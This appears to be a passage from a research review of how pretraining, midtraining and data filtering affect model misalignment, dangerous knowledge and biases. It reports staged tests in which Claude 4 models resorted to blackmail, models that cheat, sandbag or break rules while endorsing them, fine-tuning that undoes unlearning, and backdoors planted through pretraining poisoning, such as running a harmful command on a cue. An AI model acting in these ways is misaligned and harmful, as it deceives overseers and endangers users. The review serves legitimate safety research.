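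This affects how much a developer can learn from a single variant. Suppose, for illustration, that repeated runs of one recipe have misalignment rates with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between single runs of two equally good recipes would then have a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. A fall from 22 to 15 percent could easily be luck, but a fall from 22 to 3 percent would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Averaging five runs of each recipe would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.5 points but take five times the compute. That is practical for fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of advice, but much less so for a reinforcement learning run as large as o3's, so it remains unclear whether a second run of o3's recipe would have produced the same rise in reward-seeking.

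## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI before post-training

The Claude 4 models may have blackmailed people in staged tests partly because they were trained on text about AIs that do such things. If so, a base model trained on different text should behave differently even after identical post-training. Researchers call the suspected effect self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns what to expect of an AI from warnings and stories about dangerous ones, then acts accordingly when a prompt casts it as an AI. To test this, researchers have to change the text about AI in the training data and keep the rest of the training the same.

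### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one version on the ordinary mix. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organization or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

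The other two versions were trained on the ordinary mix plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the text. In one set of documents, AIs misbehave in high-stakes situations, while in the other they behave well, often after considering and rejecting the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents per question in each direction, aligned and misaligned. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. All four models received the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The last column of the table gives misalignment rates on the article questions when the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

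| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the advantage lasted through post-training. It also held on the textbook questions, so the models had not simply memorized answers.

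The effect of ordinary writing about AI is less certain. The researchers presented the options in each two-way question in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores 50 percent. The unfiltered base scored close to that, at 45 percent, and had the strongest bias toward one position. Some of the gap between 45 and 31 percent may therefore come from how the models handled the format, but guessing can't explain a rate of 9 percent.

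The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs was less misaligned than the baseline after post-training, at 21 percent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may help a model represent it distinctly, which would give post-training a clearer target. But this model's misalignment also fell sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of these documents in its training data stayed the same, and they have no good explanation for that. They trained each version only once, so chance could be part of the explanation.

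When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and Python exercises, the models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. An early draft had reported that about 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning returned the unfiltered model to its base misalignment rate, as the elasticity account predicts. The added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

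Two further results limit what we can conclude from the experiment about good character in general. The researchers also tried 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and it had a much smaller effect than the documents about high-stakes choices. They think the main reason may be that those documents resemble the test questions. The researchers also gave the same test, with the same system prompt, to two existing open models that had not been trained on these documents. OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13 percent. Both models had more pretraining and fuller post-training, so the comparison can't separate the causes, but it does show that a model can get a low score without special training documents about AI.

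### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions on the documents only late in training. Some were trained on about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, the last 9 percent of the base model's training. Others were trained on the same amount after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The rates below are for the article questions.

| Documents added | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
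|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Late documents changed the base model more than early ones did, although there were only a tenth as many. After post-training, the midtraining version kept about 80 percent of the full benefit with the system prompt and about half without it. The version trained on the documents last kept nearly all of the benefit with the prompt and about 90 percent without it.

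Timing also mattered for the odd result with misaligned documents, which helped only when they were present from the start. Models that read them late stayed worse than the baseline after post-training. A misalignment rate of 74 percent is well above chance and is the clearest evidence in the study that reading about misaligned AIs can make a model choose misaligned actions.

For a developer, the more useful comparison is between filtering and late addition. Filtering required a new pretraining run and left a post-trained rate of 28 percent. Adding documents to a base model already pretrained on unfiltered internet text about AI lowered the rate to 9 percent. Judging from this test alone, a bad expectation about AIs comes from pretraining, but a developer can change it without repeating pretraining.

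### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the base model on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), trained another on 230,000 documents about misaligned AIs, and left a third unchanged. They then gave all three copies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but left out safety training so that it could not hide the documents' effect.

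On the original two-way questions, the model trained on text about aligned AI scored best and the one trained on text about misaligned AI scored worst, as expected. All three models scored much better overall than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the differences between them were smaller.

The order did not hold in seven chat tests. One used conversations from real ChatGPT traffic that tend to draw out deception, and another was a version of the blackmail scenario. On five of the seven, the two sets of documents led to similar scores. Models trained on the documents about aligned AIs scored better on blackmail, while those trained on the documents about misaligned AIs scored better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both groups did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making AI misbehavior a more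 prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

The three models' average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. These tests included programming tasks that are impossible without cheating and scenarios where a model could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose.

The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Small models | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.9 billion weights | Similar to o4-mini; number undisclosed |
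| Tokens of documents, in each direction | 5.5 billion, or 500 million in the late versions | 340 million |
| When the model read them | Throughout, during midtraining or after it | After pretraining, with no other text mixed in |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and preference training, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-way questions, answered with one letter | Two-way questions, chats and agent tasks, with reasoning first |

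The amount of text and the insertion point are unlikely to explain the conflicting results by themselves. OpenAI's setup was close to the late-insertion version that had worked well in the small models. Its base model had probably been trained on far more text beforehand, which could have diluted the effect of the documents. They clearly still had some effect, though, because the models differed on the two-way questions.

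Differences between the tests explain more of the disagreement. Where the studies used the same questions, they agree on the direction of the effect. OpenAI found no reliable effect in chats and agent tasks, and no one tried such tasks on the small models because they were not capable enough. The January result may apply in fewer settings than it first appeared to.

Post-training could also have mattered. OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning, which the small models did not, and in most of the chat tests reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents had. OpenAI's models were also never trained on examples of an assistant behaving well in the way the documents described. Work published two months later suggests that this omission was a large part of the problem.

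### Documents that explain the examples

A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a model on machine-written documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune the model on example conversations that follow the spec.

In their demonstration, the fine-tuning conversations show an assistant with certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The researchers wrote one spec that explained these tastes by affordability and another that explained them by a fondness for America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper options in subjects such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American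 positions on economic and cultural questions. The same post-training produced different values because the models had read different explanations.

The researchers then tried the method on staged tests like the one in which Claude had resorted to blackmail. The spec discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges without tools. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on conversations with written-out reasoning about the spec, without giving them any documents first.

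| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone produced much weaker results. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because its models were given documents without matching examples. The two sets of documents also differed in content, since OpenAI's mostly described what AIs did in particular scenarios, while Li and colleagues' explained principles.

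The benefit shrinks as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many example conversations to reach a given misalignment rate as it did without them. But when the researchers increased the fine-tuning data to 80,000 examples with reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate fell almost to zero with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the methods. The documents might still have helped on a harder test, or they might only have replaced examples that a large developer could easily produce.

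Li and colleagues also compared specs. In 20 percent of cases, a bare list of five rules led Qwen2.5-32B to reinterpret its safety policies as a justification for harm. Adding explanations for the rules reduced this to 2 percent, and instead adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced it to 12 percent.

### Attempts to repeat the results

The cheese result has not held up consistently. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning, or just make it fonder of affordable or American things in general. For that they calculated

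interaction = score with both − score with fine-tuning only − score with documents only + score with neither

Suppose a model picks the cheaper option 50 percent of the time with neither the documents nor the fine-tuning, 55 percent with fine-tuning only, and 60 percent with documents only. If it reaches 65 percent with both, the interaction is zero, because the two effects add up. If it reaches 80 percent, the interaction is 15 points, and the documents have changed what the model learns from the cheese conversations.

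Of twelve such comparisons, six showed a clear positive interaction, one showed a marginal interaction, and five showed none. Llama showed a strong interaction for America and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed the reverse.

The result on the agent tests was easier to reproduce. In the same study, Qwen2.5-32B's misalignment rate was 6 percent after training on the documents and fine-tuning, and 44 percent after fine-tuning alone. Replacing 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the spec raised these rates to 31 and 65 percent, respectively. With 20 percent bad examples, the model trained on the documents returned to its starting rate of 67 percent. Qwen3-32B did not return to its starting rate until 80 percent of the examples were bad.

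#### How little it takes to override the documents

Baines and colleagues studied this weakness in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can either follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

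When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That fell to 13 percent when 164 of the 8,192 examples showed an assistant violating the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. Both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally when asked, so an evaluator who only talked to them would have missed the change.

The result looks less surprising considering that only the 164 conflicting examples provide evidence about which motive the assistant has. The other 8,028 fit both motives equally well. In real post-training data, too, most tasks may often fit both good and bad motives, while a small share accidentally rewards the bad one, for instance by letting a model pass a coding test by cheating.

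The documents also had only a weak effect on behavior that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven deciding rules, GLM followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 percent. Replacing the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions reduced the gains further.

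Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma 4 model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. With reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. Most of these results come from a single run per condition in one simple setting, and the researchers expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

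#### Confining a fault in advance

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use midtraining to control how a fault from later training spreads. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave only in a quarantine mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. They tested it without the token, hoping the model would treat the bad advice as part of quarantine mode.

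In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights, this reduced the rate of dangerous advice from 49 to 21 percent and broader misalignment from 41 to 17 percent. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But the recipe did little in a 30-billion-weight model from the same family and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-weight one. Training on six times as many documents made the 120-billion-weight model worse. When the researchers told it in ordinary words, without the special token, that it was "in quarantine mode", the rate of dangerous advice rose to 51 percent.

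Inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, was better than midtraining at preventing dangerous advice after supervised fine-tuning and about as good at preventing broader misalignment. In one reinforcement learning experiment, though, the midtrained model stayed well behaved in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run.

#### In a commercial model

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a trial with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, and conversations in which an assistant demonstrated those traits. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all of their alignment tests, including tests with tools and with a user who pressed delusions on the model over many turns. Fine-tuning on the documents improved results on most tests, often adding to the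 effect of the conversations.

The researchers spent many weeks getting the documents to work, and their attempts repeatedly damaged the model's capabilities. They think it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished model. They also found that the midtrained models could list the desired traits well before showing them in conversation, so a developer who tested only what a model knows about its spec would have stopped too early. The ship dispatcher that still praised its charter could have misled an evaluator in a similar way.

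### The case that post-training decides

Before most of these experiments, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that the worry was overblown. It responded to people who had asked the forecasters to stop publishing AI takeover scenarios in case future models learned from them.

It mainly argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. Claude 4 behaves mostly like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be and very little like the robots of science fiction. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text does not. Its unintended faults, such as sycophancy, usually come from what post-training rewarded. The group expects reinforcement learning on hard tasks to take a growing share of compute and to increasingly shape values, probably toward success by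 any means.

It also discusses the best experimental evidence on the other side, a 2025 study by Hu at Anthropic. Claude models trained on invented reports of Claude cheating were more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training directed at behavior removed most of the difference. The group says that if the effect still turns out to be serious, developers can filter the data or add millions of stories about good AIs, and that one more scenario on the internet hardly matters.

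A reader replied that the post is too dismissive of situations that post-training doesn't cover, where the reader argued that a model falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. As an example, the reader compared chatbots that encourage users' delusions to literary flatterers such as Iago.

The example is weak because such deference was rare before post-training in most of the model families that Gupta and colleagues studied. The blackmail tests support the general point better. In those tests, the Claude 4 models that AI Futures Project cites as evidence for its own side apparently fell back on their pretraining prior.

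Both views can be right about different situations. When post-training includes relevant examples, it usually outweighs what the model read about AI earlier, as the 164 conflicting ship assignments did. Post-training can also affect situations its examples don't cover. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from OpenAI's training in beneficial traits extended to domains outside that training. In situations that post-training still misses, the prior can have more influence. OpenAI's agent tests were such a situation, but the documents made no difference there, so the model may not always fall back on what it read most recently about AIs.

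OpenAI's results also count against the more pessimistic half of the forecasters' argument. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code did outweigh the effect of the documents, but the models' scores on most of the chat tests improved during that training. The scores could have improved because the models became better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI did not control for.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models will recognize flattering stories about AI as fabrications, because nothing else they read refers to those stories, and may come to distrust the people who planted them. One reply is that developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic and why they wrote them. The same reply cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked. Nobody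 has yet observed this distrust in a model, and the argument concerns models more aware of their own situation than those in the study.

### What midtraining changes about the cost of a correction

Using midtraining to address a fault in the base model costs more than covering it up with post-training alone, but far less than removing it by pretraining a new model. A full training run for one of the 6.9-billion-weight models took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000. At the same rate per token, the late version's extra billion tokens would take less than 40 GPU-hours and cost about $65. Repeating the post-training would add about 180 GPU-hours. A developer could therefore change how the base model predicts AIs will behave, and make a new variant from it, for about 1 percent of the price of a new model.

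In a commercial model, the second of those costs can be much larger. Post-training has to follow midtraining, so a developer who changes the documents must also repeat what comes after them. With M for the cost of the added midtraining, each such attempt costs

M + R + T

where R and T are the costs of post-training and testing, as before. Even if M is tiny, a fault that a developer discovers in a finished model, and traces to the base, can be expensive to correct when R is large.

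Baines and colleagues used a possible shortcut they call grafting, which avoids repeating the developer's post-training. They trained a base model on the documents, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to the finished public model. This worked well enough for them to run reinforcement learning on the result, but in one experiment the grafted model solved none of the test problems in its new programming language until they fine-tuned it further.

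Geodesic Research, the group behind the original pretraining study, has switched from full pretraining runs to midtraining, partly because midtraining worked and lets it use larger open models, and partly because AI companies said midtraining changes are easier to adopt. The group now says that training on text about good AIs doesn't solve every problem once a model goes through commercial-scale post-training.

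Geodesic also places the boundary between what is fixed and what can be changed at a different point in training, just before heavy reinforcement learning. It groups pretraining, midtraining and early fine-tuning together and calls the resulting model the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint". In its view, a developer can still revise a model's expectations about AI fairly easily up to that point, but faults the model learns afterwards may be hard to remove, especially if a capable model tries to protect them. Geodesic is now giving large open models different midtraining and early fine-tuning, then training them with reinforcement learning on agent tasks, to find out how much of the benefit of good early training remains.

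## Experiments on knowledge, biases and planted flaws from pretraining

A developer can change how a base model predicts AIs will behave by training it on a few hundred million extra tokens. Removing something the model has already learned is harder. If it has learned facts that would help someone build a biological weapon, the developer can train it to refuse questions about them or try to erase them, a process called unlearning. The developer could instead keep the relevant text out of pretraining, but that means paying for a new base model.

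### Dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with unlearning. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To search hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, they had a language model compile a list of technical terms, then flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last 50 billion tokens and restored nearly half. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much compute as the training.

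The test questions covered background knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on the public version of the test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

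For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied an unlearning method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. It trains the model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to, while activations for ordinary text stay the same. Before any further training, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. When the models were fine-tuned on text about biological threats, filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times longer than unlearning. Refusal training is no more durable than unlearning, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo either.

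Refusal training and unlearning mostly change whether a model uses its knowledge, so a little more training can bring the knowledge back. Later training may pull a filtered model toward its pretrained state, as the elasticity account predicts, but this would not restore the knowledge, because that state lacks it too. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that trained the filtered models, adds that a model ignorant of a subject is unlikely to help with it even if someone removes all its refusals.

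#### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering gave better protection. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

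The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of pretraining. This did not make the models more resistant than filtering alone. It often raised their test scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models pretrained without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering removes a precise fact because the fact comes from a small set of documents, while a general tendency does not depend on particular documents. A model may also need to have seen bad behavior to avoid it. This could help explain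 why Tice and colleagues got a much smaller benefit from filtering out text about AI than from adding good examples.

#### Stronger filters and the cost of undoing them

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens so that they could keep the rest of a document that mentioned a forbidden subject only in passing. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At the largest size, it would need about 30 times less compute than a model trained with document filtering and over 7,000 times less than one trained with token filtering. Both factors grew with model size.

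A developer would usually want such a model to decline medical questions instead of making up answers. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. So a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about, but the type of filter affects how well it learns this.

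In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained against medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it, 113 million weights | Tokens needed to undo it, 1.03 billion weights |
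|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning after pretraining added little to filtering, while suppression during pretraining made the larger model 20 times harder to restore. However, even the strongest safeguard failed after that model was trained on medical text amounting to about 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in its pretraining. All these counts are far below the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment, partly because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, which may take less training than learning the facts. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the filtered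 one after a longer round of fine-tuning.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated the cost of undoing a filter. They put one fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used at about $50. In their own experiments, they left viral proteins out of the pretraining of models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins more in larger models and had little effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, on the missing proteins restored its performance on them for $47 to $79 of computing.

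Larger models took more training to restore, but the evidence conflicts on whether that training also grew relative to pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found that the tokens needed, as a share of pretraining, grew with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank.

These prices are for an attacker who already has suitable text or sequences. Most viral protein data is public, but good data on weapons may be much harder to get. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning come from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

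#### Filtering in commercial models

Anthropic has tested removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this reduced above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent and left useful capabilities intact. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent and the unfiltered model scores 55 percent, the filtered model would score about 45 percent. OpenAI's model card for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

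A filter applies to every variant of the base, including one meant for vaccine researchers. A developer that keeps its weights private can partly avoid this by giving trusted users a database for the model to search, since a filtered model can still use information it retrieves. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents another approach, GRAM. During pretraining, the developer confines certain knowledge to a separate part of the network that can later be removed, so one pretraining run produces a model with the knowledge and a model without it. Anthropic has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or used it in Claude. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

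### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Language models make some of the same reasoning errors as people. For example, a model may prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate, although the two are equivalent. Such a bias could come from pretraining or fine-tuning. Comparing two finished models usually doesn't show which, because they differ in both.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on biases by swapping the fine-tuning data. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the instruction datasets that developers had used to fine-tune them, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. If biases come from fine-tuning, an OLMo model trained on Flan should resemble a T5 model trained on Flan.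 If they come from pretraining, it should resemble an OLMo model trained on Tulu-2.

The researchers measured 32 biases by asking questions in neutral and slanted versions. In the slanted version of the anchoring test, they first asked the model whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent to some purpose, then how much it would allocate. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

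Models from the same base had more similar scores than models trained on the same instruction dataset. The researchers measured how distinct the groups were on a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and values close to 0 mean overlapping ones. The result was 0.104 when they grouped models by base, 0.028 by instruction dataset and 0.014 at random. Pretraining therefore affected the scores more than the choice of instruction dataset did, but the groups overlapped a great deal even when sorted by base.

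The base models did not show all of these biases before fine-tuning. On one test of whether a model's beliefs distort its judgment of valid arguments, the original fine-tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. The base influenced the direction of the bias, since most of the models trained on the other base's dataset still leaned in the direction typical of their own base.

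OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining data may not explain the whole difference between them. To save compute, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which might have limited how much fine-tuning could change. But they found the same pattern in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned in full. A more important limit for developers is that both instruction datasets were general-purpose. The experiment shows that switching between such datasets does little to change a model's biases, but it didn't test data designed to remove them.

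### Reward models inherit values too

In preference training, many developers use a reward model, a language model that they have retrained to score responses. They show it pairs of responses with a record of which one people preferred, and adjust its scores to fit

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores two points higher than B, for example, the predicted probability is 88 percent. The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so it may keep some of that model's leanings.

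In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the models were based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models.

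They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Overcoming it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even after 100,000, a gap remained between Qwen-based models and those based on Llama or Gemma. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

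A developer who uses such a reward model on a base from the same family could strengthen the leaning instead of correcting it. Suppose a base answers "Freedom" 60 percent of the time and "Love" 40 percent, and the reward model scores "Freedom" 0.2 points higher. In the reweighting formula with β = 0.2, the odds of "Freedom" rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, so the finished model gives that answer 80 percent of the time. If the reward model leaned equally far the other way, the finished model would answer "Freedom" 36 percent of the time. Changing the reward model costs much less than pretraining a new base, but the developer has to notice the leaning first. Christian and colleagues mostly measured scores for one-word answers, so it is unclear how much this affects an assistant's conversations.

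### Flaws that someone plants in the data

Much pretraining text comes from the public internet, where an attacker can publish material meant to give future models a hidden flaw. This is called data poisoning. The flaw often appears only when the model's input contains a certain cue, so ordinary tests miss it.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether flaws planted in pretraining survive post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on poisoned data, then gave them clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did the same with agents of up to 4 billion weights and added reinforcement learning.

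| Planted flaw | Study | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes gibberish when the cue appears | Zhang and colleagues | Survived, in up to 100% of replies |
| Reveals its private instructions when the cue appears | Zhang and colleagues | Survived |
| Gives false or slanted comparisons, with no cue needed | Zhang and colleagues | Survived |
| Answers harmful requests when the cue appears | Zhang and colleagues | No measurable increase in unsafe replies |
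| Runs a harmful command when the cue appears | Hu and colleagues | Survived, in up to 92.7% of tests |

Safety training most directly addresses the one flaw that did not persist after post-training. The post-training data contained many examples of an assistant responding safely to harmful requests, but probably none that showed how to respond to the cue. Even so, safety training did not restore normal behavior, and the models often produced incoherent text when the cue was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models might have retained the flaw.

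In the agent experiment, a model failed a test if it ran the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. The largest model failed 92.0 percent of tests after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With a different kind of cue, the final failure rate was 10.5 percent. Tests of the base models rarely revealed the flaw, because these models had not yet learned the chat format in which the cue was presented. The finished models performed normally on ordinary tasks.

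Other evidence suggests that planted flaws can be easy to remove. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that simulated alignment training almost eliminated a planted flaw in a model with 6.9 billion weights. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples removed much of the effect, though the researchers had planted that flaw during fine-tuning. Removal may therefore depend on the type of flaw and on how closely the corrective examples match it.

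### Targeted corrections and larger models

Across these experiments, general-purpose post-training often left the effects of pretraining in place, while targeted training could change them cheaply. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not teach the filtered models about biological threats, but fine-tuning on the missing subject can restore knowledge for less than $100. Enough preference data closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and a small set of examples weakened a planted flaw. To correct a model this way, a developer has to know what to target. The target is fairly easy to identify when it is a body of knowledge, harder when it is a slight preference among values, and hardest when it is a flaw whose cue only the attacker knows.

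Nearly all the models trained for these studies had 7 billion weights or fewer. Pretraining one of the biology models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 46 times as many by the same estimate, and a training run of 10^26 operations would be about 4,400 times as large as the biology model's.

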